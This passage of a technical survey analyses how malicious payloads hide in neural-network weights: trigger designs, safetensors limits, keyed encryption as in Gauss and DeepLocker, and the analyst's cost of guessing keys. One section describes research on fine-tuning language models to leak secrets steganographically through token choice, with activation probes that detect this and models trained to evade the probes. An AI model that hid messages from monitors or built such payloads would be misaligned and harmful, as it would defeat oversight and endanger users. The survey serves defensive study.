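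The 2026 attackers could probably have hidden their final program in the weights, since at 1.07 MB it would fit within PermaNet's capacity for Codestral 22B. But once users were willing to run a script, a download was easier. It also let the attackers replace the malware at any time without changing the repository, whereas changing a payload in the weights requires publishing a new copy of the model.

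### What weights-only formats remove

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent model files from containing code. A safetensors file stores arrays of numbers and the information needed to read them, such as each array's name and shape, but no instructions for Python to carry out. Opening one can't start an extractor unless the loading software has a bug.

Files in this format also have no graph in which to hide code. The user's own software supplies the layers and operations, then fills in the weights. JFrog describes a similar protection in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. The library accepted only the weights of TensorFlow models, so it never ran the code in their Lambda layers. Users who opened the same models with the regular Keras library did not get this protection. PyTorch's 2025 change keeps the old file format but stops the standard loading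 function from executing code in it.

A file in a weights-only format can still carry a payload, because any number is acceptable as a weight. Wood and Stringer recovered their test picture from a safetensors file, but they ran the extractor themselves, since the format prevents the file from running it on its own.

The format also does not protect a user who runs a script from the same repository. HiddenLayer linked the May 2026 attack to six other repositories with nearly identical scripts. Five of them had names containing "GGUF", a common file format for quantized language models. Users who chose these repositories for a familiar format would still have been at risk if they ran the script, because the danger was outside the weights file.

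Converting a model from pickle to safetensors also carries risks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer demonstrated a way to compromise safetensors, starting with a malicious PyTorch model. Converting a pickle file requires opening it, which can run its instructions unless the software blocks them. Nothing in the safetensors format shows whether someone altered the numbers during conversion, so a converted file is only as trustworthy as the person or service that converted it.

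Safetensors is still worthwhile despite these limits. Every attack that put malicious code in the pickle instructions would have failed if the user had accepted only safetensors files. Once the model file and its graph are ruled out as places to hide code, a defender can concentrate on the scripts that come with the model and the software that uses it.

### Language models that put hidden content in text

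An agent is a system that lets a language model take actions, such as writing and running code. If a behavioural backdoor makes the model write a malicious command, the agent runs it, so the model file needs no extractor and can be in a weights-only format.

The command must appear as text before the agent runs it, so a person or a filter can examine it. An attacker might therefore want to disguise it as a harmless-looking paragraph. Research on secret messages in model output gives an idea of how practical this would be, although those messages were stolen data, not programs.

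In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) fine-tuned language models to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt. The attacker divides the model's vocabulary into two halves, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, and trains the model to choose each token from the half that matches the next bit of the secret while still writing fluent text. Each letter takes eight bits, so a 32-token answer can carry all four. The answer looks like an ordinary summary of a document, but someone who knows how the attacker divided the vocabulary can read the secret from it.

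At one bit per token, a 100 KB program would need 800,000 tokens. Accuracy is a greater obstacle, because the best configuration in the paper got all 32 bits of a message right in 78% of tests. A 1,000-byte script would need 250 such messages in a row to be correct, which would practically never happen unless the attacker added error correction. Some software would also have to decode the text before an agent could run it, so the attacker would again need an extractor. A model that writes its malicious code in plain form is the more realistic danger for agents.

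The method does work for leaking short secrets, however, and is hard to detect from the output. Statistical tests compare a suspect model's output with a normal model's, but harmless fine-tuning also changes the output. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas calculate that a model could, in a favourable case, hide ten bits per token while its probabilities shift by only 0.026 nats (a unit for the difference between two sets of probabilities). They expect ordinary fine-tuning to cause a much larger shift.

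They therefore looked at the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. A probe is a small statistical model that learns to predict something from these numbers. The first test used 32 probes per layer, one for each bit of the hidden message. At the last layer, most of the probes' accuracy scores were between 95% and 100% on the altered models, compared with about 60% on the original models. The main exception was a scheme that used the model's own representations both to turn letters into bits and to divide the vocabulary.

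These probes require the defender to know how the attacker encodes the bits. A second kind avoids this requirement by trying to recover the model's internal representation of the secret directly. The defender puts known secrets into test prompts and checks whether the probe recovers them more accurately from the suspect model than from the original. This test succeeded for every scheme that an outside reader could decode. In a harder control, where even the attacker could not recover the secret from the text, the second kind of probe failed only on one fully retrained model, while the bit probes succeeded in only three of eight cases.

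The probes detect a secret as it moves from the prompt to the output. They would not detect a payload in low-order bits or row order, because an extractor reads those directly from the stored weights. The hidden program does not have to appear in the activations at all. The defender also needs access to the activations, which a company has for a model on its own servers but usually not for one it uses through an online service.

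In a follow-up paper, *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five language models with 8 to 14 billion weights to leak four-character secrets. A linear probe caught all but Qwen3 14B, and a probe made from a small neural network caught all but Llama 3.1 8B, so it took both probes to catch all five. The researchers set the alarm threshold to give 5% false alarms on the original models, so a model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose might set off the alarm more often.

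An attacker can also train a model to evade the probes. The researchers trained five models this way, and all five evaded both types of probe. The models still leaked the complete secret in 58% to 79% of tests, and they lost 1% to 8% of their average performance on other tasks. The researchers' analysis suggested that the models hid the secret by combining it with the many possible ways of wording the same content. To leave the models less variation to use, the researchers wrote test prompts with a fixed sentence structure in which only the topic words changed. On these prompts, both types of probe detected all five models again.

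## Triggers computed from the model's input

An extractor that waits for a chessboard to appear in front of a camera can check the numbers that an image classifier computes from the pixels, instead of the pixels themselves. Tilting the board or dimming the lights changes nearly every pixel, so comparing pixels with a stored picture soon fails. The classifier's numbers change less, because training has adjusted its weights until pictures of the same kind of object give similar results from different angles and in different light.

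A trigger that uses the model's output also has far fewer numbers to check. Liu and colleagues point out that a typical ImageNet classifier receives 154,587 values (227 × 227 pixels in three colours) and returns 1,000 logits, the raw scores for its classes. The last layer has to compare the logits anyway to choose an answer, so a trigger placed there needs little extra code. Models for sound and text also turn their input into scores that a trigger could check, but researchers have mostly tested the idea on images.

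### Exact scores and rank orders

The simplest trigger that Liu and colleagues designed is an exact comparison. The attacker gives the model the chosen image, records the logits and stores them with the extractor. The extractor compares the logits for every new input with the recorded ones and acts only if they all match. In the laboratory test, which used this trigger with ideal test data as the input, a chessboard image led to the deletion of user data.

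The exact comparison failed completely when they printed the chessboard and showed it to the device's own camera, because camera noise made the logits slightly different in every picture. *Attacks on machine learning models based on the PyTorch framework*, by Bidzhiev and Namiot, also describes an exact match as practically impossible, because long decimal numbers would have to agree in every digit. The method is realistic only if the attacker can deliver the same image file again. Even then, rounding differences between processors could change the logits.

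Liu and colleagues therefore tried comparing only the order of the scores. Suppose the trigger image gives three classes the scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and a later photograph of the same object gives 0.55, 0.13 and 0.32. Every score has changed, but the first class still scores highest, followed by the third and then the second, so the rank trigger still matches. In the camera test, they varied the angle, rotation, distance and brightness. The order held under small variations but often changed under large ones.

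To make the order steadier, they retrained the model's output layer on copies of the chessboard image with strong simulated distortions. They expressed the desired order as numerical training targets, evenly spaced and adding up to one. For example, if the first of four classes should score highest, followed by the fourth and then the third, with the second left out, the targets are 0.5, 0, 0.17 and 0.33. They call the result a fine-tuned rank trigger.

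They compared the designs on AlexNet with 1,000 ordinary photographs and 100 altered chessboard images, graded in 25 levels of distortion. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines two quantities:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Precision is the share of activations that came from trigger images, and recall is the share of trigger images that caused an activation. A perfect trigger scores 1. The exact comparison's score fell from 0.64 to about 0.1 as the distortion grew. The rank trigger's score stayed near 1 up to about distortion level 10, then fell to about 0.2 at level 25. The fine-tuned version's score stayed near 1 throughout.

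Liu and colleagues also tested a trigger that activates whenever the model predicts a particular class, as many behavioural backdoors do. Distortion hardly affected it, but it scored low at every level of distortion because ordinary pictures in the same class also activated it.

The near-perfect result probably overstates how well the fine-tuned trigger works, since its training and test images both had simulated distortions. It also did better than the plain rank trigger in the camera test, but the paper gives no figures for that comparison. The F1 score also doesn't distinguish missed targets from false alarms. A trigger that misses half its targets but never fires by mistake scores 0.67, and so does one that catches every target but fires just as often on ordinary pictures. The second would be much worse for an attacker trying to stay hidden.

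### How many scores to compare

A longer order of scores is harder to match by accident. Three scores have only 6 possible orders (3 × 2 × 1), while ten have 3,628,800. If all orders were equally common, one ordinary picture in six would activate a three-score trigger.

Some orders are much more common than others. A photograph of a terrier raises the scores of several dog breeds together, so orders with dogs near the top occur often, and many other orders hardly ever do. The reliability test by Liu and colleagues used four of ten scores, which can fall in 24 orders. If each order had been equally common, about 42 of the 1,000 ordinary photographs would have matched, and F1 could not have exceeded about 0.83. The rank trigger scored close to 1, so its order must have been far rarer than one in 24. Perhaps the chessboard produced an unusual order, or perhaps the four scores also had to be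 the highest of the ten, which would give 5,040 possibilities.

A long order breaks more easily than a short one. An order of ten scores contains nine neighbouring pairs, and the trigger fails if any pair swaps places. Suppose each pair keeps its order in 98% of pictures, independently of the others. Three scores would then stay in order in 96% of pictures, ten in 83%, and all 1,000 scores of an ImageNet classifier practically never. Scores near the bottom of a long list are often almost equal, so real orders of that length would be even less stable.

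### A face as the trigger

Wang and colleagues based their trigger on a feature vector, the list of values that a middle layer produces for an input, instead of on the network's output. They trained a small face-recognition model with two outputs, one for the actor David Schwimmer and one for everyone else. The layer before the output had 128 units. They turned each unit's value into a 1 if it was positive and a 0 otherwise, and stored the 128 bits that Schwimmer's face produced as the reference.

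The model reached 99.15% accuracy on its test images. Wang and colleagues then hid the WannaCry ransomware in the last two bytes of each weight and checked that neither the accuracy nor the 128 bits had changed. The check was necessary because the trigger relied on the same weights, and changing them too much could have stopped it from recognising its target.

The demonstration used a program that stood in for video software. It took a webcam picture every three seconds, looked for faces and passed them to the model. Each match of all 128 bits raised a counter by one, and each mismatch lowered it by one, though never below zero. When the counter passed five, which took at least six matches, the program extracted and rebuilt the payload, checked that it was intact and ran it. Extraction, including the check, took less than ten seconds.

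The counter allows for occasional failures, because it tends to rise if a face matches in more than half of the pictures and to fall back towards zero otherwise. If the 128 bits varied independently and each kept its value in 99% of pictures, all of them would match in only 28%, which is too few. The demonstration worked, so the bits must either have been much steadier than this or have tended to change together.

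The bits can be correlated, so the chance of a false match can't be calculated from their number alone. If all 128 bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a stranger's face would match all of them with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and a false activation would practically never happen. But if all 128 bits always agreed with each other, there would be only two possible patterns.

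Such agreement is likely in the model that Wang and colleagues built, because its output layer uses those 128 units only to decide whether the face belongs to the target. In the extreme case, every unit would encode only that distinction, so all other faces would give one pattern and the target another. Any stranger whom the model mistook for the target would then match on all 128 bits, and the false-match rate would equal the rate at which the model makes this mistake. The model misclassified 0.85% of its test images, or about one in 118, counting both missed targets and false matches.

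The real rate probably lies between these extremes. The stored pattern has 55 ones and 73 zeros, which looks random, but one pattern cannot show whether the bits vary independently from face to face. Wang and colleagues tested the camera with pictures of other celebrities as well as the target, but they did not report how often the other faces matched. Measuring that would require a large collection of strangers' faces, including people who look like the target.

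Bidzhiev and Namiot mention four types of trigger in their abstract, but their paper, which they cut from 37 pages to 15, describes only the three by Liu and colleagues. The fourth is probably the feature vector, because *MEASER* (2025), a study of malware hidden in openly available language models, lists it with the other three. *MEASER* leaves more advanced triggers for language models to future research.

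### A second network beside the first

Many phone apps contain a compiled model that an attacker can't easily retrain. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) avoids retraining by adding a small detector network next to the original model. This attack is a behavioural backdoor, but later work on hidden code used the same structure.

The addition forms a second path from the model's input to its output. On this path, the detector estimates the probability that the trigger object is in the picture. If the estimate is above one half, the attacker's chosen answer replaces the model's own. A neural network has no "if" instruction, so Li and colleagues built one out of ordinary arithmetic:

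output = m × (attacker's answer) + (1 − m) × (original answer)

Here m is 1 when the detector finds the trigger and 0 when it does not. For example, a classifier that tells cats from dogs normally gives its original answer, "cat", for a picture of a cat. If the picture contains a red alert icon, m becomes 1 and the classifier answers "dog". In a security camera, the same change could let an intruder carrying the trigger object pass unnoticed.

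The detector has about 30,000 weights and added less than 2 milliseconds to the running time of the five classifiers that Li and colleagues tested. They also tried the attack on 116 Android apps, and 54 still worked normally with the altered model. Another 34 were protected because they did not run after being repackaged.

Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *MalModel*, turned this structure into a trigger for a hidden program. Their attacker takes an existing app, hides a payload in its model, adds a detector, alters the software that runs the model, and publishes the result. The detector no longer affects the model's answer. Instead, the altered software reads the detector's result and starts the payload if the detector has found the trigger. They managed to modify 24 of 58 apps from Google Play, and most of the failures involved models with several inputs or outputs.

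The triggers were reflections, motion blur and eyeglasses. In one test, an app that recognises traffic signs stole the user's text messages after the camera image blurred. In another, a face-recognition app sent out a list of installed apps when it saw someone wearing glasses. All three triggers are common, so they mainly delay the payload and do little to single out a victim. A tester who shakes the phone or wears glasses could set off the payload without knowing it exists.

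Hua and colleagues are inconsistent about when extraction happens. They first describe it as following the trigger, but in their timing tests the app extracts the payload at start-up and runs it once the trigger appears. With a 9.63 MB payload, one model's start-up time rose from 0.7 to 7.6 seconds. They suggest that running the extraction in parallel would shorten this delay. Extracting the payload at start-up also exposes it to a memory scan, even if the trigger never appears.

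### Missed and false activations

Each of these triggers can miss an input the attacker chose or act on one the attacker did not choose. The table gives approximate rates for both errors in the two designs with separate detectors, calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy in the two papers.

| Detector | Trigger | Trigger images missed | Ordinary images that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
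| Li and colleagues | Alert icon on a phone screen | 11% | 2% |
| Li and colleagues | Handwritten letter T | 42% | 1% |
| Li and colleagues | Face mask | 27% | 12% |
| Hua and colleagues | Reflection | 0.3% | 5% |
| Hua and colleagues | Motion blur | 11% | 4% |
| Hua and colleagues | Eyeglasses | 2% | 3% |

The figures for Li and colleagues are more realistic because they come from photographs taken by 30 volunteers. But the sample is small, and the rates in the last column correspond to two, one and ten false activations among 86 ordinary photographs. The same detector missed 6% of the handwritten letters in artificially generated images and 42% in the volunteers' photographs. Hua and colleagues added their reflections and blur to the pictures by computer, so those two triggers may also do worse in real use.

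An attacker can set the detector to act only when it is 90% sure, rather than 50%, which reduces false activations but misses more triggers. Li and colleagues write that they could not get perfect precision without losing recall. They accepted some false activations, which lowered the accuracy of the five classifiers by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. A false activation lowers accuracy only if the original answer was right, so these losses imply that the detector reacted to between 1.3% and 2% of ordinary pictures.

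That rate is tolerable for a behavioural backdoor, because users take an occasional wrong label for an ordinary mistake. It is much more serious for hidden code, because each false activation runs the payload, possibly on a tester's isolated machine. At a rate of 2%, a test with 100 unrelated pictures has an 87% chance of running the payload. To have an even chance of processing 10,000 pictures without a false activation, a trigger would need a false-activation rate below about one in 14,000.

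The published tests are too small to show that any of these triggers achieves such a rate. Liu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned trigger on 1,000 ordinary photographs. Even if none had activated it, the true rate of false activations could still be as high as 0.3%, or about one every 17 minutes at one picture every three seconds.

Missed activations usually matter less to the attacker. Li and colleagues note that someone holding the trigger object can move it closer or change the lighting. An attacker waiting for a particular person to walk past can't do this, but if the camera keeps taking pictures, the trigger has many chances to work.

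Requiring several matches, as Wang and colleagues did, makes false activations much rarer when the pictures are unrelated. If each picture has a 3% chance of a false match, six in a row would happen less than once in a billion attempts. But successive pictures from a camera usually show the same person in the same place, so a stranger who matches once may well match again. A tester who uses shuffled photographs could therefore miss a trigger that a minute of continuous video would set off.

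### What an inspector can find

An input trigger has to store some description of the inputs that activate it and compare new inputs with that description, so an inspector can look for the stored description and the comparison.

| Design | Stored reference | Comparison | Other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores (Liu and colleagues) | The recorded logits | Equality with the new logits | Altered softmax code |
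| Rank order (Liu and colleagues) | An order of classes | Equality after sorting | Altered softmax code and, in the fine-tuned version, a retrained output layer |
| Feature vector (Wang and colleagues) | 128 bits | Equality with the signs of a middle layer's values | Code that reads the middle layer and counts matches |
| Added detector (Hua and colleagues) | The detector's weights and a threshold | Detector's result against the threshold | A second path through the graph and altered model software |
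| Output backdoor (Li and colleagues) | The attacker's chosen answer | Detector's result against one half | A second path through the graph, but no extractor |

The added detectors are the easiest to notice. Hua and colleagues describe their extra branch as conspicuous and recommend that app auditors scan for such structures. A rank trigger adds no network, so an inspector has to look for it in the altered softmax code.

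Ordinary programs make similar comparisons, so finding one doesn't prove an attack. Face unlock on a phone compares a feature vector with a stored one, and many programs sort a classifier's scores to show the five most likely answers. The suspicious step comes after a match, when the extractor turns weights into bytes and runs them.

An inspector who finds the stored 128-bit reference still doesn't know whose face produces it, and Wang and colleagues argue that working backwards from the bits to the face is hard. But the inspector may not need the face. In all the designs with a hidden program, the extractor can rebuild the payload whether or not the condition holds, so the inspector can bypass the comparison on an isolated machine and examine the payload. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that their payload needs no encryption, unlike the one in DeepLocker, an earlier IBM design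 in which the model's output is the decryption key. This avoids a suspicious encrypted file but lets anyone who finds the extractor recover the payload.

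## Triggers from the environment and payloads locked by a key

An extractor can check the machine it runs on, or the machine's surroundings, instead of the model's input. These environmental triggers are much older than neural networks. The main way to hide them from an analyst, which is also much older, is to encrypt the payload with a key that only the right environment can supply.

### Dates, machines and places

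A logic bomb is code that waits inside a program for a condition and then does something harmful. If the condition is a date or time, the code is also called a time bomb. *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) examines several pieces of Linux malware with trigger conditions. One was an altered copy of the program that changes passwords, and it gave users privileged access to the machine if they entered "satori" as their new password.

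MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps public catalogues of attackers' methods. MITRE D3FEND's *Execution Guardrails* lists network share names, attached devices, files, domains and IP addresses among the values malware can check for. For phones, MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails* (2022) adds location. Malware can also check for installed software and equipment. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, checked for industrial control systems from one manufacturer in a particular configuration.

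Much malware also tries to detect a sandbox, an isolated machine on which analysts run suspicious programs. MITRE ATT&CK distinguishes this kind of check from a guardrail. A sandbox check lets the program continue unless it finds known signs of testing, while a guardrail lets it continue only if it finds a value specific to the target. An analyst can get past a sandbox check by making the test machine look ordinary, but to get past a guardrail, the analyst has to make the machine resemble a particular target, which the analyst may not know.

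Dates are the easiest of these conditions to test. Sharif and colleagues cite earlier work that found time bombs by changing the clock of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Someone testing a downloaded model can do the same, but trying many dates takes time, and the trigger may also depend on something else.

### From a check to a key

An analyst who finds a plain check can usually read the condition from it. If the code compares the machine's name with a stored name, the stored name identifies the target. The analyst can also bypass the comparison, as with an input trigger. Some tools do this automatically by saving the program's state at each branch, following one path, then going back to follow the other.

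Stuxnet had no protection against such analysis. According to the blog post *On Gauss* (2012), researchers quickly decompiled its payload and worked out which systems it was looking for.

*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) had already described a method for preventing this. The method was meant to protect programs that travel through networks on their owner's behalf. For example, Alice wants to search a patent database for a smoke detector with a snooze alarm without revealing her idea to the database's owner. Her program has to recognise the phrase without containing it.

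Their solution uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. Computing a hash is easy, but there is no practical way to work backwards from the hash to the text, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Suppose the condition is that a value N, such as a particular machine's name, is present. The programmer encrypts the instructions with the key

K = H(N)

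and stores only the encrypted instructions and the number

M = H(H(N))

On each machine, the program collects the names it can see and hashes each one twice. If a result equals M, the program has found N, and hashing N once gives the key K. An analyst who takes the program apart finds M and the encrypted instructions, but neither N nor K. If the analyst makes the program skip the comparison, it decrypts its instructions with the wrong key and produces meaningless bytes.

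Riordan and Schneier saw that criminals could use this method too. They describe a "directed virus" that would run its special instructions only inside one company's network, using a key made from the name of a machine there. They also note that an analyst who has both the program and the environment that activates it can learn everything, and that one without the environment can still guess values of N and test each against M.

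For years, anyone who wanted to use the idea in malware had to design the program around it. Sharif and colleagues cite the Bradley virus, which Eric Filiol presented in 2005, as an example. They built a tool that applied the method to existing programs automatically. It searched the source code for conditions of the form "if X equals c", replaced c with its hash and used a key derived from c to encrypt the code that followed. The tool hid the code behind 87 of the 92 malicious triggers in their test programs.

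The conditions in the other five were poorly suited to supplying a key. Two depended on a yes-or-no flag, which leaves an analyst only two values to try. One tested whether two values were different, so many values satisfied it and there was no single one to use as the key. The last two compared program names with a list in a separate file, so the tool had no fixed value to work with. A range also lacks a single value, so the tool could not hide an attack set for any day from the 11th to the 19th unless someone first rewrote the condition as nine separate dates.

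The same restriction applies to input triggers in models. A detector that reports whether its score is above one half supplies a single bit, so it can't usefully lock a payload. An exact pattern, such as the order of scores or a string of bits from a middle layer, could supply a key, but the key's strength would depend on how many patterns an analyst had to try.

### The cost of guessing

If a condition has V possible values and an analyst can test r of them per second, trying them all takes

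T = V / r

seconds, and the right one turns up after half that time on average. The table assumes a billion guesses a second, a rate that a single modern graphics card can exceed with a simple hash function. It also assumes that every value is equally likely.

| Condition | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| A date within a given ten years | 3,650 | 4 microseconds |
| One of a million known machine names | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond |
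| An order of ten scores | 3,628,800 | 4 milliseconds |
| Six lower-case letters | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 0.3 seconds |
| A 32-bit whole number | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 seconds |
| Ten lower-case letters | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 39 hours |
| Ten letters of either case or digits | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 27 years |
| A uniformly random 128-bit number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

How well a 128-bit key protects a payload depends on where the key comes from. If it is derived from a date, an analyst only has to try dates, not all of the roughly 10³⁸ possible keys.

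These figures make the results of Sharif and colleagues look less alarming. They rated 28 of the 87 hidden triggers as medium strength because the condition was a whole number. If those numbers have 32 bits, an analyst who knows the method can now open all 28 in about two minutes. They rated the other 59 as strong because the condition was text, but one of these texts was "satori", only six lower-case letters long.

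Longer text may also be easier to guess than its length suggests. One of their examples is a program that starts recording keystrokes when it receives the command "startkeylogger". Trying every combination of 14 lower-case letters would take about 2,000 years. But the command is three ordinary words, and trying every sequence of three words from a list of 10,000 would take 17 minutes.

Most real conditions are harder to guess than the date but easier than the random number, because the attacker has to use something already in the target's environment. People tend to choose words when they name machines, folders and companies. Some machines hold long random identifiers, but an attacker must know one in advance to use it, which is hard for someone who publishes a model for strangers to download.

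Malware that has already reached its target doesn't have this problem. Song, Royal and Lee's *Impeding Automated Malware Analysis with Environment-sensitive Malware* presents two techniques that tie a program to the first machine it infects, so that a copy taken to a laboratory fails to run properly. In a real case, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails* (2020), the hacking group APT41 encrypted payloads with the Data Protection API, a Windows service whose keys are specific to a user account or machine. Neither approach protects a payload in a model on a public repository, because the file is not yet tied to any machine.

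A date alone makes a poor key, so Riordan and Schneier proposed a server that releases a new secret each day. The programmer would obtain a key for a future date from the server, and the program would keep requesting the current secret until that date arrived. An analyst couldn't compute the secret early by trying dates. But the program would need a network connection, and its repeated requests would be visible. The usual threat model assumes that the attacker cannot contact the model after delivery, so the attacker has no strong way to lock a payload by date.

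Requiring several values together increases the number of guesses an outsider needs much faster than drawing one value from a longer list. Suppose a program needs three machine names from the same network. If the network has 100 machines, there are a million ordered sets of three, and the program can try them all in moments. An outsider choosing from a million names would have to try up to 10¹⁸ sets, which would take 32 years at a billion a second. This protection depends on checking the names together. If the program stores a separate hash for each name, the outsider can find them one at a time with at most three million guesses.

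### The encrypted module in Gauss

The best-known real example of a keyed payload is Gauss, an espionage program that the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2012. It stole browser passwords, bank login details and information about the machines it infected. Kaspersky (2012) recorded more than 2,500 infections in under three months. One module, called Godel, contained encrypted code that the company's analysts could not decrypt. This code arrived on USB sticks, which suggests that its target had no internet connection.

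Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* (2012) explains how Godel looks for its key. Godel lists the folders in which Windows searches for programs, along with the names of certain items in the folder for installed software. For every possible pair of entries, it joins the two, adds a salt of 16 fixed bytes, and hashes the result with MD5. It then hashes the output 10,000 more times. If the final hash matches a stored one, Godel repeats the process on the same pair with a different salt to get the decryption key.

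Each part of this procedure makes guessing harder. The salts differ between the known versions, so an analyst can't reuse a table of hashes computed for one version on another. Each guess takes 10,000 rounds of hashing, so an analyst who can compute a billion hashes a second can test only about 100,000 guesses a second. The use of pairs adds the most difficulty. A machine with 50 entries on its list has 2,500 pairs to check. One reader of *On Gauss* timed the 10,000 rounds at about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, so Godel would need around 12 seconds to check them all. An analyst with a million candidates for each half of the pair would need nearly four months at a billion hashes a second.

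Kaspersky tried millions of pairs without success and asked the public for help. At 100,000 guesses a second, ten million pairs take less than two minutes, so this failure is weak evidence that the lock is strong. The right names were probably not on the company's list. Godel tries a name from the software folder only if it begins with a character that comes after "z" in the computer's numbering. From this, Kaspersky concluded that the target program's name is probably written in a script such as Arabic or Hebrew, or begins with a symbol such as "~".

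Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) reports that the key has 128 bits, but its length is largely irrelevant. *On Gauss* argued that anyone who opened the module would do so by guessing file names, so Kaspersky needed powerful graphics cards more than it needed a cryptographer. Developers soon adapted Hashcat, a password-guessing program, for this purpose. It is unclear whether anyone has succeeded. abc882 (2020) asked on the Hashcat forum, in *What ever happened with Gauss?*, and received no reply.

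Gauss is good evidence that a keyed payload can frustrate skilled analysts even when they have the whole program and understand how it works. Its designers could have protected the payload even more. Quarkslab's *Bradley, hash and decrypt, Gauss* compares it with the Bradley virus, which had several encrypted layers and ran its payload only after the earlier layers had checked that the environment was safe. In Gauss, the encrypted parts seem to be decrypted together, so a single correct pair would probably reveal everything.

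### Why measurements make poor keys

A program reads the same folder name every time, but its readings of a position, a voice or a face vary slightly. A hash function turns even the smallest difference into a completely different key.

Rounding can remove small differences, but it also leaves fewer values to guess. If an attacker wants a payload to open at one place and divides the Earth's surface into squares ten metres wide, an analyst could try all of the roughly 5 × 10¹² squares in 85 minutes. Satellite positioning is often wrong by several metres, so the position reported by a phone on the target's desk would keep moving between neighbouring squares and often produce the wrong key. Squares one kilometre wide would give a much steadier result, but an analyst could try all 510 million of them in half a second. An analyst who suspects a particular city has far fewer to try.

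Riordan and Schneier describe another way to tolerate changes, called secret sharing. It divides a key into pieces so that, for example, any three of five can rebuild it. The payload could then open even if two of the five expected values had changed. But in their version, the program also stores a hash for each value to recognise the pieces, which lets an analyst guess each value separately.

IBM's DeepLocker took a third approach and used a neural network, whose output is steadier than the pictures it receives.

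### DeepLocker

IBM researchers Marc Stoecklin, Dhilung Kirat and Jiyong Jang presented DeepLocker at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018. IBM built this proof of concept to find out how attackers might combine existing AI models with existing malware techniques. In the demonstration, the researchers hid the WannaCry ransomware in a video-conferencing application. The application passed camera images to a neural network, and the ransomware ran only when the network recognized a chosen person's face.

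Wang and colleagues describe the two parts of the network that turned a face into a key. The first was a face-recognition network, which converts a picture into a feature vector. Two photographs of the same person give similar but not identical vectors (one value might be 0.61 in the first and 0.58 in the second), so hashing them would give unrelated keys. The attacker therefore trains a second network to produce the same predefined key from all the target's vectors. This training needed only about ten pictures of the target. For anyone else's face, the combined network produces numbers that do not decrypt the payload.

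The network's output therefore replaced both the comparison and the stored answer. Ordinary face-recognition software ends with a decision, such as "this is the target", and an analyst can change the code that acts on that decision. DeepLocker had no such decision to change, because the program had no key without the right output.

IBM (2018) claimed that this concealed the kind of target (such as a face or other visual clue), the particular target and the purpose of the payload. The network could also use sound, location or features of the computer system. Stoecklin told SecurityWeek that it could recognise a journalist from the writing style of the documents on their computer (*IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology*, 2018).

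The first of IBM's three claims is the weakest, because an analyst could see that the application in the demonstration was feeding camera pictures to a neural network, and would guess that it was looking for a person. The third is the best supported, since the payload is unreadable without its key.

The second claim depends on how many faces an analyst has to try. IBM argued that nobody can list every possible condition, which is true of pictures, but the analyst needs only one that works. If the network can process 1,000 faces a second, trying a million photographs would take about 17 minutes. As with Gauss, the search would succeed only if the list contained the right entry, but a collection that size may well include a suitable photograph if the target is a public figure.

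The analyst may not need a photograph of the target. A network that gives the same key for new pictures of one person, in different light and from different angles, may also give it for people who look similar. If one stranger in 10,000 produced the key, the analyst would have to try photographs of about 10,000 strangers on average, which takes ten seconds. Even a 128-bit key would then offer no more protection than a four-digit code. A stricter network would give the key for fewer strangers but would also fail more often to give it for the target.

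Another difference from Gauss is that cryptographers design hash functions to resist inversion, and many people have tried to break the standard ones, whereas DeepLocker's network had learned its key from a few photographs. The analyst had all the weights that produced the key, and IBM's argument doesn't rule out a method that recovers the key from them without any faces. IBM's description of the trigger as "almost impossible to reverse engineer" is therefore a reasonable guess about the tools of 2018, but it isn't supported by a security proof.

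IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018) states that antivirus programs and sandboxes failed to detect the malware. This is expected, because an antivirus program that looks for WannaCry's code cannot find it while it is encrypted, and the target's face never appears on camera in a sandbox. The result is weaker evidence that the malware would escape an analyst who knows the method and examines the application by hand.

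IBM's researchers had not seen such an attack outside the laboratory, but they wrote that they "would not be surprised" if someone were already using one. Stoecklin told eWEEK (*IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*, 2018) that DeepLocker was entirely self-contained, so a defender could not catch it by watching for a download from a control server. IBM recommended looking for applications that behave unexpectedly. Ilia Kolochenko, the head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that existing defences could deal with AI-assisted attacks and that he saw "absolutely no reason for panic".

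A neural network helps an attacker lock a payload only when the trigger condition is noisy, like a face or a voice. A program can read an exact configuration of equipment and software directly. Before DeepLocker, Gauss showed that an attacker can lock a payload to such a configuration with ordinary hashing. SecurityWeek suggested that Stuxnet would almost certainly have escaped analysis if its payload had been inside DeepLocker, but Stuxnet checked for a particular configuration, so locking its payload didn't require a neural network.

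### Keyed payloads in model weights

DeepLocker hid an encrypted payload in an application and used a neural network only to produce the decryption key. EvilModel stores its payload unencrypted in the network's weights, so an analyst who extracts it can read it without finding the face that triggers it.

Wang and colleagues count the absence of a suspicious encrypted file as an advantage, but this advantage is smaller when the payload is hidden in a model's fraction bits, which already look random. They also note that a sophisticated attacker could add encryption.

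Encrypting the payload would also make false activations less harmful to the attacker, because a near match gives a wrong key and the tester sees at most a failed decryption. The payload still runs if a false activation produces the exact key.

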